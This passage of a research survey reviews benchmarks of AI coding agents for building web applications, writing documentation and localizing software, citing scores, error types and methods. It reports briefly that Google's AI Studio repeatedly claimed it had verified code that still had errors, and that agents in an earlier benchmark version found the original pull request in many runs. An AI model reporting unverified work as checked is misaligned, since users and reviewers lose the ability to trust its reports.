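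The scales differ, so the increase in scores down each column proves little by itself. GPT-5.4's change in rank is more informative. It came second to last of six models in UI2App, yet it did twice as well as Gemini on Vibe Code Bench and also beat Claude. A model that can build a messaging site with accounts and search can write a working cart, so its score of 6.9 must come largely from not inferring that the cart should work, or from having no chance to test it. Gemini's case is different because it also did poorly when it had a description and hours to work.

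Even GPT-5.4's lead over Claude depends on the harness and settings. In OpenAI's own Codex, GPT-5.4 scored 48.5% on Vibe Code Bench, below both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's results. To isolate the effect of describing the behavior, a test would give the same models the same screenshots under the same procedure, with and without a description. None of these benchmarks does this.

### Scores of the newest models

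When Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) introduced Vibe Code Bench in March, the best of 16 models passed 61.8% of the tests. By November 11, Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 92.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 91.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.6%. In the same harness, Sonnet's score rose from 22.6% for version 4.5 to 51.5% for version 4.6, 81.3% for version 5 and 92.4% for version 5.5.

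These results supersede most of the earlier evidence on described behavior. Models can now build a working web application from a page of text, though it was reasonable to claim in 2025 that they couldn't. But an application has 20 to 60 tests, and at a 93.8% pass rate, one with 40 tests would fail two or three of them on average. No model consistently produces applications that pass every test. Which tests fail matters a great deal, because a Delete button that ignores the user's ticks destroys photos, while a broken sort button is only an annoyance.

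UI2App tested none of these newer models. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on vaguer requests, using 369 collected from real users. Half were no longer than 105 characters, and 63.4% left something important unclear. Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 17 models, but the ranking is relative and doesn't show how often the models correctly guessed what users had left unclear.

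The study also found that an application's appearance is a weak guide to how well it works. Models that made attractive applications generally made usable ones too, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two average scores, but across individual applications the correlation was only 0.36. Appearance can therefore help someone choose a model, but they still have to use a particular application to judge whether it works well.

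### Testing by operating the interface

Automated tests of web pages traditionally use a script that clicks a named element and checks the result. This is difficult with generated applications, because one model may call its delete button "delete-btn" and another "removeSelected". Researchers can still write scripts that don't depend on such names. *WebWorld* (2026) describes a benchmark with 6,000 scripted tests for 400 requests. The tests consist of steps such as clicking, typing, hovering, pressing a key and resizing the window.

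Most of the benchmarks above use an agent as the tester instead. Vals AI's agent receives instructions in ordinary language, such as to log in and then open the profile page. It opens the application, finds and operates the right controls, and checks at each step whether the expected result appeared. A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, so a test with fewer than ten steps allows no failures. This testing costs $10 to $20 per application, while the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model can build one for about 60 cents.

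An agent with a vague instruction such as "test the login" may stray from the task or find an unintended way around a broken control. For each test, He and colleagues therefore give the agent a goal, a list of actions and a definition of success. They also split long chains of actions into separate tests where possible. If one test covered browsing, the cart and payment, a fault in browsing could make the payment page look broken.

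Liu, Zou and colleagues let the agent explore freely, without a fixed list of tests, and guide it with code coverage, a record of which lines of the program have run. When three actions in a row reach no new code, another model reads the unused code and suggests what to try. The photo program's tester might learn from this that the program has code for locked files, and then look for a locked file to try. In the median application, this guidance raised the share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3%. Where coverage stayed below 70%, the usual reason was a fault in the application itself, such as an error on the first page that blocked everything behind it.

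### What a clicking tester misses

The tester's verdicts can be wrong. He and colleagues had people review 250 of their agent's verdicts, and 218 (87.2%) were correct. An error rate of about 13% is tolerable when models fail half the tests. If Vals AI's tester made mistakes as often, its mistakes would outnumber the failures it reports for the best models, and a two-point difference between those models would mean very little.

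*EvoWeb* (2026) limits its tests to what an agent can do by clicking and typing in about six operations, which rules out hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation. These tests would miss the keyboard faults that Huq and colleagues found.

Movement also causes problems. Yang and colleagues describe a Super Mario game by Claude Opus 4.7 that had all the expected code. The judge gave it 8 out of 10 for function based on the code and a first look at the page, but the score fell to 7 when an agent played the game and the jump was too short to clear the first gap. The researchers record video for this reason. Even with video, their judge agreed with people on which of two pages worked better only 52.9% of the time, compared with 32.1% without it.

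People can also be poor judges of whether an application works. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that their automatic scores matched human preferences in 85.3% of 197 comparisons. In one of the clearest disagreements, the person preferred a polished application that crashed during its main task over a plainer one that worked.

Other faults never appear on the screen. A tester that presses Delete and sees the photos vanish from the list may record a success even if the files are still on the disk. Ordinary clicking also doesn't reveal that the server accepts requests from people who haven't logged in. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) argues that such weaknesses can come from the design as well as the code, because coding agents decide which parts of a system to trust, often with little human review.

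The assistant's assurance that its code works is weak evidence. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) follows a single application built with Gemini 3.8 Flash. After every round of changes, Google's tool reported that it had verified the code, but the application still contained errors, some elementary. For the photo program, a better check is to press Delete on a copy of a folder, then open the copy and see which files are left.

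## Writing user manuals and reference documentation

Coding agents write useful descriptions of code, although anyone who needs the details still has to read the code. They are less reliable at updating user manuals. The pages they write can look right but leave the reader unable to finish a task. This problem is more common than invented features, which are rare.

### Two kinds of reader

Developer documentation tells programmers what the code does, where each part is and how to call it. For the photo program, it might contain this entry:

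`find_duplicates(folder)` returns groups of files with the same fingerprint and skips files it can't open.

A user manual helps someone get a job done with the finished program. Its readers need to know which folder to choose, what the ticks mean and how to get a photo back if they delete the wrong one. The code contains every fact in the developer's entry, but little about what users are trying to do or what might worry them. Bhat, Bui and Guo (2026), in *Look Before You Prompt, and After*, note that software can partly generate a reference from source code, whereas the writer of a tutorial has to decide what to teach, which examples to use and in what order.

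A README, the introduction on a repository's front page, usually serves both kinds of reader. It explains what the project is for, how to install it and how to use it.

### From source code to a reference

An agent can read the whole photo program at once, but a repository with a million lines of code doesn't fit in any current model's context. Documentation systems split a repository that large into pieces, describe each one and combine the descriptions.

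*CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) documents a repository in several steps. First, an ordinary program lists the functions and classes and records which ones depend on which. CodeWiki uses this dependency graph to find the entry points, which nothing else in the repository depends on, such as the command a user types. It then divides the repository into modules and smaller modules. An agent documents each of the smallest modules and can consult the module's source code and the graph. If a module is too complicated, the agent splits it and passes the parts to other agents. When the agent finds a function from another module, it links to that module's page instead of describing the function again. Finally, a model writes the page for each larger module from the pages of the smaller ones, ending with an overview of the repository.

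For the photo program, CodeWiki would first write pages on fingerprints, grouping and deletion, then write the overview from those pages. If the deletion page wrongly says that the program keeps the newest file, the overview will probably repeat the mistake.

Other systems divide the work differently. DocAgent goes through individual functions in order of dependency, so it can describe the fingerprint function before the function that uses it. A separate agent checks the drafts. *RepoSummary* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups code by feature, because the folders in a repository can be a poor guide to what the program does. In the iTrust project, one folder holds 45 files, about a third of the repository, and a summary of that folder listed almost everything the program does. RepoSummary summarizes each function and file, then groups functions that call one another or have similar summaries.

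On three Java projects, this raised the share of human-documented features that the generated text fully covered from 61.2% to 71.1%. The system also found 53.0% of the correct links between features and files, up from 29.9%, but a new developer who relied on those links would still miss almost half of the relevant files.

### Testing the reference

Hoang and colleagues tested CodeWiki on seven repositories of 86,000 to 1.4 million lines, each mainly in a different programming language. Three models turned each project's official documentation into a rubric. Three judges, one of them a model that had also helped write the rubrics, then decided whether the generated documentation met each requirement. CodeWiki, using Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 68.79%, compared with 64.06% for DeepWiki, a commercial system.

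The results behind the average varied widely by project. CodeWiki beat DeepWiki by 18.54 points on a TypeScript project but lost to it on the C and C++ projects, scoring 64.17% and 42.30%. Hoang and colleagues attribute the losses to constructs that are hard to analyze, such as manual memory management. No human thoroughly checked the rubrics, and the judges compared the documentation with the rubric rather than with the code. The scores are therefore a better measure of topic coverage than of accuracy. In a small trial, three people made nine comparisons and preferred CodeWiki's documentation in seven.

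A more practical test is whether someone can use the documentation to find things out. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, tested this with models in the role of developers. They collected 4,170 features from the history of 12 Python projects and used 480 of them in the evaluation. For each feature, a model received relevant extracts from the documentation and answered three questions:

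- Does this version of the program have the feature?
- Which files implement it?
- Which technical details belong in the gaps in this description?

These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the longest extracts, about 4,000 tokens:

| What the model could consult | Feature exists | Files | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.63 | 31.55 | 19.66 |
| DeepWiki | 56.09 | 57.25 | 26.37 |
| Developers' own documentation | 62.97 | 68.17 | 28.09 |
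| DocAgent | 63.13 | 65.96 | 28.26 |
| RepoAgent | 69.53 | 71.11 | 30.05 |
| RepoAgent and the source code | 76.25 | 80.39 | 31.31 |

Guessing would score 50 in the first column. The second column gives an F1 score, which falls when the model names a wrong file or misses a correct one. The third gives the percentage of gaps the model filled exactly.

RepoAgent, which describes each function using information from the whole dependency graph, did better than the developers' own comments and documents. DeepWiki did worst, probably because it writes broad summaries of modules, while the questions ask about specifics. Documentation helped much more with finding the right files than with filling in details, and adding the source code improved the results further, so a generated reference is a poor substitute for the code itself.

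Questions like these can also reveal differences that an LLM judge misses. In one example, a judge with no knowledge of the repository gave full marks to two descriptions of the same code. A model filled all four gaps correctly when given one description, but got none right when given the other.

Wang and colleagues then gave generated documentation to SWE-Agent, a coding agent, and asked it to fix 57 reported problems. RepoAgent's documentation raised the number it solved from 25 to 30 (43.86% to 52.63%). The paper calls this a 20% improvement, which is correct as a relative figure. The result is encouraging, but five more problems are too few to establish that generated documentation helps agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also reports that reference pages written for people can mislead agents.

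### READMEs and the value of an outline

Some systems assign planning, writing and checking to separate agents. In *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation*, Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a single model on 180 repositories. They removed each original README and had GPT-5.1 write a new one from the source code and configuration files.

The single-agent version searched the code for material for each of the usual sections and wrote the whole file in one reply. In the multi-agent version, one agent described the project, another planned the sections, and two writers drafted them. A reviewer searched the code for evidence to support each claim and returned faulty sections to the writers with criticism, but after three failures in a row the system accepted the latest draft.

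The multi-agent version used 56,242 tokens per README on average and took 78 seconds, compared with 7,840 tokens and 40 seconds for the single-agent version. The READMEs from both versions were about equally similar to the originals. The single-agent version scored 0.2007 and the multi-agent version 0.1964 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

For 20 of the repositories, the researchers also tried a third version, in which a person wrote the outline and the agents did the rest. They checked each README against a list of 12 commonly recommended sections, and an LLM judge used the same list to score how useful the README was.

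| README | Recommended sections present | Judge's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 7.25 |
| Multi-agent | 69.6% | 7.55 |
| Multi-agent with a person's outline | 75.0% | 8.60 |
| Original | 66.7% | 7.36 |

The human-written outlines raised the judge's score more than the extra agents did. The option with these outlines also used the most tokens, 79,196 per README, because they were more detailed and led to more drafting and checking.

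The originals lost marks partly for sections specific to their project, which don't appear on a list of standard sections, so their low score doesn't show that they were worse READMEs. More seriously, no measure in the study tested whether the statements were true. The reviewer may have removed many errors, but these scores wouldn't show it.

### Maintainers accept most changes to documentation

Documentation needs updating whenever the software changes, and agents already do much of this work in open-source projects. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) found that agents had submitted 1,478 of the 1,997 documentation pull requests in a collection of projects that use coding agents. According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), maintainers accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes and 66.1% of their new features.

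The higher rate could mean that agents are good at documentation, or that maintainers read it less carefully than code. Yamasaki and colleagues looked at 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 102 of them, the person deleted no more lines than the agent had added, and on average 86.8% of the agent's lines survived. Those 102 include 41 files in which the person deleted nothing. These counts don't show whether anyone checked the text. They also come from a loosely defined collection, since 29.0% of the agents' "documentation" pull requests didn't change any documentation files.

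### A stricter test of updates

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests documentation updates against the standard of an experienced technical writer. Its 292 items come from open-source projects such as Helm, which installs programs on clusters of computers, and PostHog, an analytics tool. The agent receives the code and documentation as they were before a real change, along with either the code change itself or a user's report that something is missing. It has one attempt and no internet access.

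The agent should edit the documentation for 205 items and leave it unchanged for the other 87. For example, if the photo program starts moving deleted photos to a folder called "Removed", where they stay for 30 days, the manual needs new text. If a change only makes the program compute fingerprints faster, the manual should stay as it is.

A model with internet access drafted the rubrics after studying each change, sometimes by installing and running the software. A model from a different developer then critiqued the draft, and the two exchanged messages about disputed requirements, 28 in one case. For the 205 items that need an edit, the rubrics contain 3,273 requirements. Of these, 798 are critical, meaning that failing one should block the change by itself, for example by giving a dangerous instruction or omitting something the reader needs for the main task.

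The score for one update starts from this formula:

`100 × (requirements passed − prohibited things included) / requirements that apply`

The result can't go below 0, and a single critical fault limits it to 60.

Suppose ten requirements apply to the manual's new page on deleting photos. The page correctly describes the Delete button, the ticks and the folder choice, but leaves out the "Removed" folder and how to restore a photo from it. Meeting nine of the ten requirements would give the page 90, but it gets 60 because the one it fails is critical.

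Maintainers of some of the projects helped to check this procedure. They agreed with the automatic decision about whether an edit was needed on 41 of 42 items. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of 242 requirements that maintainers had approved independently, but only 59.8% of 361 generated requirements had a match in the maintainers' lists. Many of the unmatched ones were routine checks that reviewers don't usually write down, but some were improvements that maintainers might not insist on. The scoring model agreed with a human reference on 310 of 330 verdicts, though one of the paper's authors had settled the disputed cases in that reference.

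### The scores of seven agents

The main results come from 117 items whose rubrics Liu, Silva and colleagues have kept private. Of these, 82 need an edit and 35 don't. Quality is the average score over the 82, with zero for a missed update. Correct abstention is the share of the 35 that the agent left alone. The composite score is the harmonic mean of the two. For the best agent, Qwen3.8 Max, the calculation is:

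`2 × 34.1 × 77.1 / (34.1 + 77.1) = 47.3`

The arithmetic mean would be 55.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so an agent that never edited anything would score zero despite abstaining perfectly.

| Model | Composite | Quality | Correct abstention | Updates without a critical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.6% | 39.0% |
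| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 82.9% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 85.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 28.6% | 36.6% |

The best agent for a project depends on who decides when to edit. If a person does, GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest of the seven, and GPT-5.5 moves from last place to second. If the agent reviews every code change and decides for itself, needless edits become a serious problem. Liu, Silva and colleagues estimate that about six routine pull requests need no change to the documentation for every one that does. At their measured rates, GPT-5.5 would make about four needless edits for each needed one, and Claude Opus 4.8 about one. The real numbers are probably lower, because the benchmark leaves out easy cases such as pure reorganizations of code. A person has to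 review every needless edit, and someone has to translate it if the manual exists in other languages.

Updates that people wrote and maintainers merged can also fail, so a composite of 47.3 doesn't mean that an agent is half as good as a technical writer. One human-written update, which scored 44.4, told users of the cost-tracking tool OpenCost to store a key in a part of the system that the program couldn't read. However, Liu, Silva and colleagues chose the four human examples because they were faulty, so they don't show what a typical writer would score.

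The last column of the table may be the most useful for a project that wants to publish updates without checking them. For most items that needed an edit, even the best agent failed to produce one without critical faults.

### Accurate pages with missing steps

Liu, Silva and colleagues also examined 1,267 updates to see what was wrong with them. An update could have several faults, and these were among the more common or notable ones:

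| Fault | Share of updates |
|---|---|
| A step, decision, check or way to recover is missing | 45.5% |
| The text misdescribes something real | 36.6% |
| A central concept or capability is missing | 32.5% |
| A prerequisite, such as a permission or version, is missing | 21.0% |
| Readers are unlikely to find the information | 20.7% |
| The page doesn't explain who needs the feature or why | 19.9% |
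| Another page still has the old information | 13.3% |
| The text invents something | 6.1% |

The photo manual's page that omits the "Removed" folder belongs in the first row. Every sentence on it can be true, so a reviewer who checks each one against the code will find nothing wrong. The omission matters only when someone deletes the wrong photo and turns to the manual for help. If they assume the photo is gone and don't restore it, the program may erase it permanently 30 days later.

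Misdescriptions were six times as common as inventions, though the two are not always easy to distinguish. In one update, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Helm 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when it installs or upgrades a release, Helm's term for an installed copy of a program. This is true for new installations, but a release created with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches. Although the agent explained this exception further down the page, anyone who read only the opening would be wrong about the default for those releases.

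The agents' working records point to three main causes. In 36.0% of cases, the agent explained an interface without considering how readers use it. In the Helm error, for example, a reader with an old release wants to know what will change when they upgrade. If the agent had reread its first sentence with that reader in mind, it would have noticed that the sentence gave the wrong answer.

In 33.1% of cases, the agent stopped searching before it found the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. For example, an agent working on the photo manual might see a function called `move_to_removed` and assume that photos stay in the folder indefinitely, without opening the file that sets the 30-day limit.

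In 30.1% of cases, the agent edited the first suitable page and didn't look for others. For example, it might correct the photo manual's page on deleting but leave the list of common questions saying that deletion is permanent. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it updated the documentation of Jujutsu, a version-control program. The code change introduced a new type of value, which three functions in the reference now returned. The agent described the type and corrected the entries for two of the functions but missed the third. It also didn't warn that converting the new type to ordinary text can fail. The update scored 44.4.

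These are largely failures to judge when to stop investigating. Agents did not work noticeably harder on difficult items, and how long an agent worked was not clearly related to the cause of its errors. More time may therefore not help if the agent spends it polishing an incomplete account. Asking agents to think about the reader's goal, or to list every affected page before they write, might help more. Liu, Silva and colleagues tried such measures informally but ran no controlled comparison.

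### How far the DoGBench results apply

DoGBench tests only updates to existing documentation, so its scores don't measure how well an agent can plan or write a whole manual. Each agent tried each item once, so the scores also don't show how much an agent's work varies between attempts. A language model scored the work, checking commands and examples against the available evidence without running every procedure. Some items may be wrongly labeled as needing no edit, because the label is based on whether anyone changed the documentation within 90 days.

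The lack of internet access probably mattered little. On items that no agent handled well enough to merge, agents tried to fetch outside information needed for a correct update in only 10 of 683 attempts. The restriction also kept agents from finding the original pull request, which they had done in 31% of runs in an earlier version of the benchmark.

Two authors are affiliated with Promptless, which sells documentation agents and benefits if general agents seem inadequate. The maintainers' checks and the published development items make the results easier to trust, but an independent replication would be valuable. The seven agents tested don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably score higher.

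### Tutorials with screenshots

A manual for a program with a GUI usually needs pictures, and a model that has only read the code can't supply them. *From Task to Tutorial* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solved this for Excel by having an agent carry out each task before writing about it.

The system first makes a vague request specific. For example, it turns "Add a title" into an instruction to add a certain title to a certain table, and it picks a suitable spreadsheet. The agent then performs the task using screenshots and the hidden names of the controls, the kind of information that screen readers use. At each step, it saves a picture and a record of what it did. The system uses a model to judge whether the task succeeded and discards the failures. The system then removes repeated steps, draws a red box around the place to click and writes the instructions from the record.

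This method prevents some of the errors in DoGBench. The button names match the screen because the agent has just used those buttons, and the steps normally lead to the result because the agent has already reached it by following them. The generated tutorials can also include steps that experts forget. The generated tutorial for adding a tool to Excel's toolbar had seven steps. Tutorials by experts often merged several of these and left out the last, which confirms the change.

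Because of the filter, many tutorials never get written. With GPT-4.1, its best model, the agent completed 39.58% of 1,559 real tasks. It completed 61.78% of a sample of Word tasks and 63.13% of a sample of PowerPoint tasks. Ten people rated the finished Excel documents, and those produced with GPT-4.1 averaged 4.55 out of 5 overall and 4.67 for correctness. These ratings cover only the tasks that passed the filter.

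The filter also makes mistakes. It disagreed with people on 9.5% of 200 attempts. If every disagreement were a failed attempt that the filter passed, about a quarter of the tutorials would describe a task that didn't work. The high marks for correctness suggest that the share is much smaller.

Using GPT-4.1, the system produced a tutorial in about four and a half minutes for 28 cents, while an expert took about two and a half hours. Microsoft, where most of the researchers work, used the system to write about 1,400 help articles in three weeks. Users engaged with them 9% more than with the earlier articles. This is good evidence that an agent can produce many publishable help pages, though engagement doesn't measure how many readers finished their task.

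To turn such pages into a complete manual, someone still has to choose the tasks, put them in order and explain the ideas they share. The method also records only successful attempts. For example, an agent that ticks the right photos and presses Delete never needs to open the "Removed" folder, so its tutorial won't explain how to recover a photo unless someone adds "get back a deleted photo" to the list of tasks.

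Bhat and colleagues analyzed interviews with 17 technical writers who use LLMs and found that they assembled tutorials from many replies, often replacing a single sentence at a time. The writers ran the code examples and compared the facts with official sources, and these checks took up much of the time they had saved on drafting. The researchers then built an editor in which writers can run code beside the text, and tested it with 16 people. Participants checked code as they drafted, whereas before they had left this until the end or skipped it. They also felt more confident in their tutorials, though this is weaker evidence than a count of the remaining errors would be.

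## Translating interface text and manuals into other human languages

Large language models now translate general text between widely used languages about as well as professional translators, and sometimes better. A program's text is harder to translate because its messages contain placeholders, change with the numbers in them and have to fit on the screen, and the manual has to use the same words as the buttons. Models rarely damage a placeholder, and a short script can find most of the damaged ones. Mistranslations are much more common, and finding them usually takes someone who knows both languages and the program.

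### Moving the text out of the code

Localization means adapting a program's text, numbers, dates and layout to another language and region. It starts in the code. Suppose the photo program asks for confirmation before it deletes anything, and the programmer has written the question like this:

`question = "Delete " + count + " files?";`

A translator would get two fragments, "Delete " and " files?", and couldn't change the word order or adapt the noun to the number. The programmer therefore gives the whole message a name and moves it to a catalog, a file with an entry for each piece of text:

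`"confirm_delete": "Delete {count} files?"`

The code now looks up `confirm_delete` and passes in the number. The Polish catalog uses the same names, so the program can switch languages without code changes.

A coding agent can move the interface text of a whole repository into a translation catalog, but it has to distinguish text for people from text for the program. If the program marks a photo in its database with the word "deleted", translating that word in one file would break code in other files that checks for it. The opposite mistake, overlooking text meant for people, leaves English on the screen, often in an error message that few people see. Developers look for such leftovers with a fake translation, in which a script replaces every catalog entry with an accented copy such as "Ðéļéţé {count} ƒîļéš?". Any plain English still on the screen was never moved into the catalog.

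Dogru and Martín Mor (2026), in *From Tool Use to Technological Agency*, describe LoopCAT, a translation editor built with OpenAI's Codex that has English, Catalan and Turkish catalogs for its own interface. Students can practice by correcting machine-made drafts, loading the corrected catalog and trying the result in the running program, which also checks for damaged placeholders. The paper proposes this as a classroom exercise and reports no results from students.

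### Keeping placeholders and tags intact

The model has to copy the placeholder `{count}` exactly. If it translates the name into Polish and writes `{liczba}`, the program has no value with that name, and may crash or ask the user to confirm the deletion of "{liczba}" files. The model also has to preserve the tags that mark bold text or links.

A script can compare the source and translated catalogs and list every placeholder or tag that is missing or new, but this check doesn't detect placeholders in the wrong place. For example, a translation of "Moved {file} to {folder}" that swaps the two placeholders still contains both, so it passes.

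Game text, like interface text, is full of placeholders, tags and fixed terms. *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's November 2026 report on its translation model of the same name, includes human ratings of game translations. Each percentage is the share of samples with at least one error of a given type. "Off-target" usually means text in the wrong language.

| Model | Total score | Placeholder errors | Terminology errors | Tag errors | Off-target |
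|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 89.6 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 0.08% | 0.54% | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.6 | 0.15% | 0.27% | 0.46% | 0.58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.3 | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.65% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 83.4 | 0.42% | 1.15% | 1.38% | 2.81% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 83.2 | 0.35% | 0.81% | 1.38% | 2.11% |

At GPT-5.5's placeholder error rate of 0.15%, a program with 5,000 strings would have 7 or 8 broken ones (0.0015 × 5,000 = 7.5). The lowest rate in the placeholder column would mean 4 and the highest 21. The number of strings with terminology errors would range from 4 to about 58.

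Tencent tested its own model on a test it designed with the team behind its game Honor of Kings. The competing models in this table are also older than those in the rest of the report, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The differences between the top models are too small to be a reason to prefer one to another. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,600 samples, in which 0.08% is only two samples and 0.15% is four. The gap between the large models and the two small ones at the bottom is more convincing because it appears in every column.

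The report says that localization needs no additional manual effort once a game's developers have connected the model to their tools. But the model breaks a placeholder in one string out of 1,250, so its output needs at least an automatic check. Given its total score of 89.6, the output may also have faults that such a check wouldn't find.

### One English sentence, several Polish ones

A model could translate "Delete {count} files?" as "Usunąć {count} plików?" and keep the placeholder intact. The sentence is correct for five files but wrong for two, because *plik* ("file") changes with the number just as the word for photos does:

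| Number of files | Correct question | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usunąć 1 plik? | one |
| 2 | Usunąć 2 pliki? | few |
| 5 | Usunąć 5 plików? | many |
| 12 | Usunąć 12 plików? | many |
| 21 | Usunąć 21 plików? | many |
| 22 | Usunąć 22 pliki? | few |

The Polish word *plik* ("file") goes only with the number 1. Numbers that end in 2, 3 or 4 take *pliki*, except those that end in 12, 13 or 14. All other whole numbers take *plików*, including 0 and 21. Russian has a similar system but treats 21 like 1, so copying the Russian rule would produce the wrong Polish form for 21. Fractions need a fourth form (*1,5 pliku*), which a count of files never uses.

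In a widely used notation, where # stands for the number, the Polish catalog entry with all the forms is:

`{count, plural, one {Usunąć # plik?} few {Usunąć # pliki?} many {Usunąć # plików?} other {Usunąć # pliku?}}`

When the program runs, a library applies the Polish plural rule to the number and picks the text, so the model only has to write the forms. The English entry also needs separate singular and plural forms, since the original message would read "Delete 1 files?" for a single file. Japanese needs only one form and Arabic needs six, so a catalog with two slots, copied from English, doesn't work for every language.

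Casual testing can easily miss this fault. The version with *plików* is correct for 72 of the numbers from 1 to 100, so a tester with twelve duplicates will see no error. A better test uses 1, 2, 5, 12, 21 and 22.

The wording of a translation can affect how many words must change with the number. In Polish, "{count} photos deleted" could become *2 zdjęcia zostały usunięte*, but with five photos the noun, verb and participle all change (*5 zdjęć zostało usuniętych*). In the impersonal *Usunięto 5 zdjęć*, only the noun depends on the number. If a program can't handle plural forms, the translator can write *Liczba plików do usunięcia: {count}* ("Number of files to delete"), which is stiff but correct for any number.

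### Short labels and consistent terms

A long sentence usually shows what its words mean. A button may have only one word, and "Open" can be a command or a description. Polish uses different words for the two, and the description also changes with the gender of the noun it refers to:

| Use of "Open" | Polish |
|---|---|
| Button that opens a file | Otwórz |
| Title of the window where the user picks a file | Otwieranie |
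| Status of a file (*plik*, masculine) | Otwarty |
| Status of a session (*sesja*, feminine) | Otwarta |
| Status of a repair request (*zgłoszenie*, neuter) | Otwarte |

A model asked to translate only the word "Open" into Polish has to guess its meaning. It will most likely choose the command, which is wrong wherever the word means something else, such as the status of a file. A better model can't solve this, because the information isn't in the text. The programmer can solve it with separate entries such as `button_open` and `status_file_open`, each with a comment about its use. If every "Open" in the program shared a single entry, they would all get the same Polish word. A coding agent has an advantage over a chat model because it can look up where the code uses each entry.

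Terms also have to match across the product. Polish has at least two ordinary words for "delete" on a computer, *usuń* and *skasuj*. Either is fine on a button, but if the button uses one and the manual uses the other, the reader may look for a button that doesn't exist. This mismatch can easily happen when the model translates the interface text and the manual separately.

The usual remedy is to include a glossary, a list of terms with their approved translations, in the model's context each time. Someone has to compile the glossary first. WMT, a yearly conference with machine translation contests, held a separate contest on terminology in 2026. The organizers' report is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them," according to the program in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

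### Numbers and dates

A model rarely needs to convert numbers or dates in interface messages. If a message contains a placeholder such as `{date}`, a library can fill in 7/3/2026 for an American user and 3.07.2026 for a Polish one.

A model translating a manual has to convert number formats as well as words. In Polish, "a folder of 40,000 photos" should become *folder z 40 000 zdjęć*. Polish uses the comma as its decimal mark, so a reader may take "40,000" for forty.

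Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested this in August with five small open models that run on an ordinary computer. They translated sentences with numbers, dates and times between English and German. Each value could earn one point for being right and another for having the right format. Kaye compared a plain request with three other methods:

| Method | Accuracy, region not named | Accuracy, region named |
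|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Formatting rules in the prompt | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| Separate correction of the values | 26.9% | 28.4% |

The rules were short statements, such as that German uses a decimal comma and a 24-hour clock. Kaye calls both gains from them statistically significant, but only the gain with the region named meets the paper's own threshold (*p* = 0.004 against a limit of 0.0083), and the other narrowly misses it (*p* = 0.011).

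The rules also helped some models more than others. When no region was named, the best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 78.9% with or without the rules, while TowerInstruct rose from 48.7% to 55.5% with them. Most of TowerInstruct's gain came from translating times, where its English-to-German accuracy rose from 20.5% to 51.3%. The rules seem to help mainly when a model doesn't already apply them.

Some errors changed the facts. Models turned *14 Uhr* (2 p.m.) into 2:30 p.m., or dropped the day from a date. The separate correction step did badly partly because two models kept returning an example from their instructions instead of the real text.

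These models are far smaller than the ones behind current coding assistants, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how Claude or GPT would do. Kaye cites an earlier study of Chinese and English in which most models, including commercial ones, translated slightly more than 90% of numbers correctly. Even that rate would leave dozens of wrong values in a long manual. A script can also help find these errors by reading the numbers in both versions according to each language's rules and listing those that differ.

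### LLMs against human translators

WMT's main contest compares translation systems with one another and with human translators. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that human translations ranked first in five of six language pairs in the 2022 and 2023 evaluations. In 2024, human translations ranked first in none of three, placing between second and ninth. These figures cover only language pairs in which annotators classified each error by type and severity.

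The 2025 contest was larger. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 60 systems, with human evaluation in 16 language pairs. The texts included news, social media posts, stories and transcribed speech, and the organizers picked difficult ones where they had enough material. In 14 of the pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes the score depend less on a general impression. In the other two pairs, a formula computed the score from the type and severity of each error.

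These are the average scores of three well-known models and the human translators in some of the pairs:

| Translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
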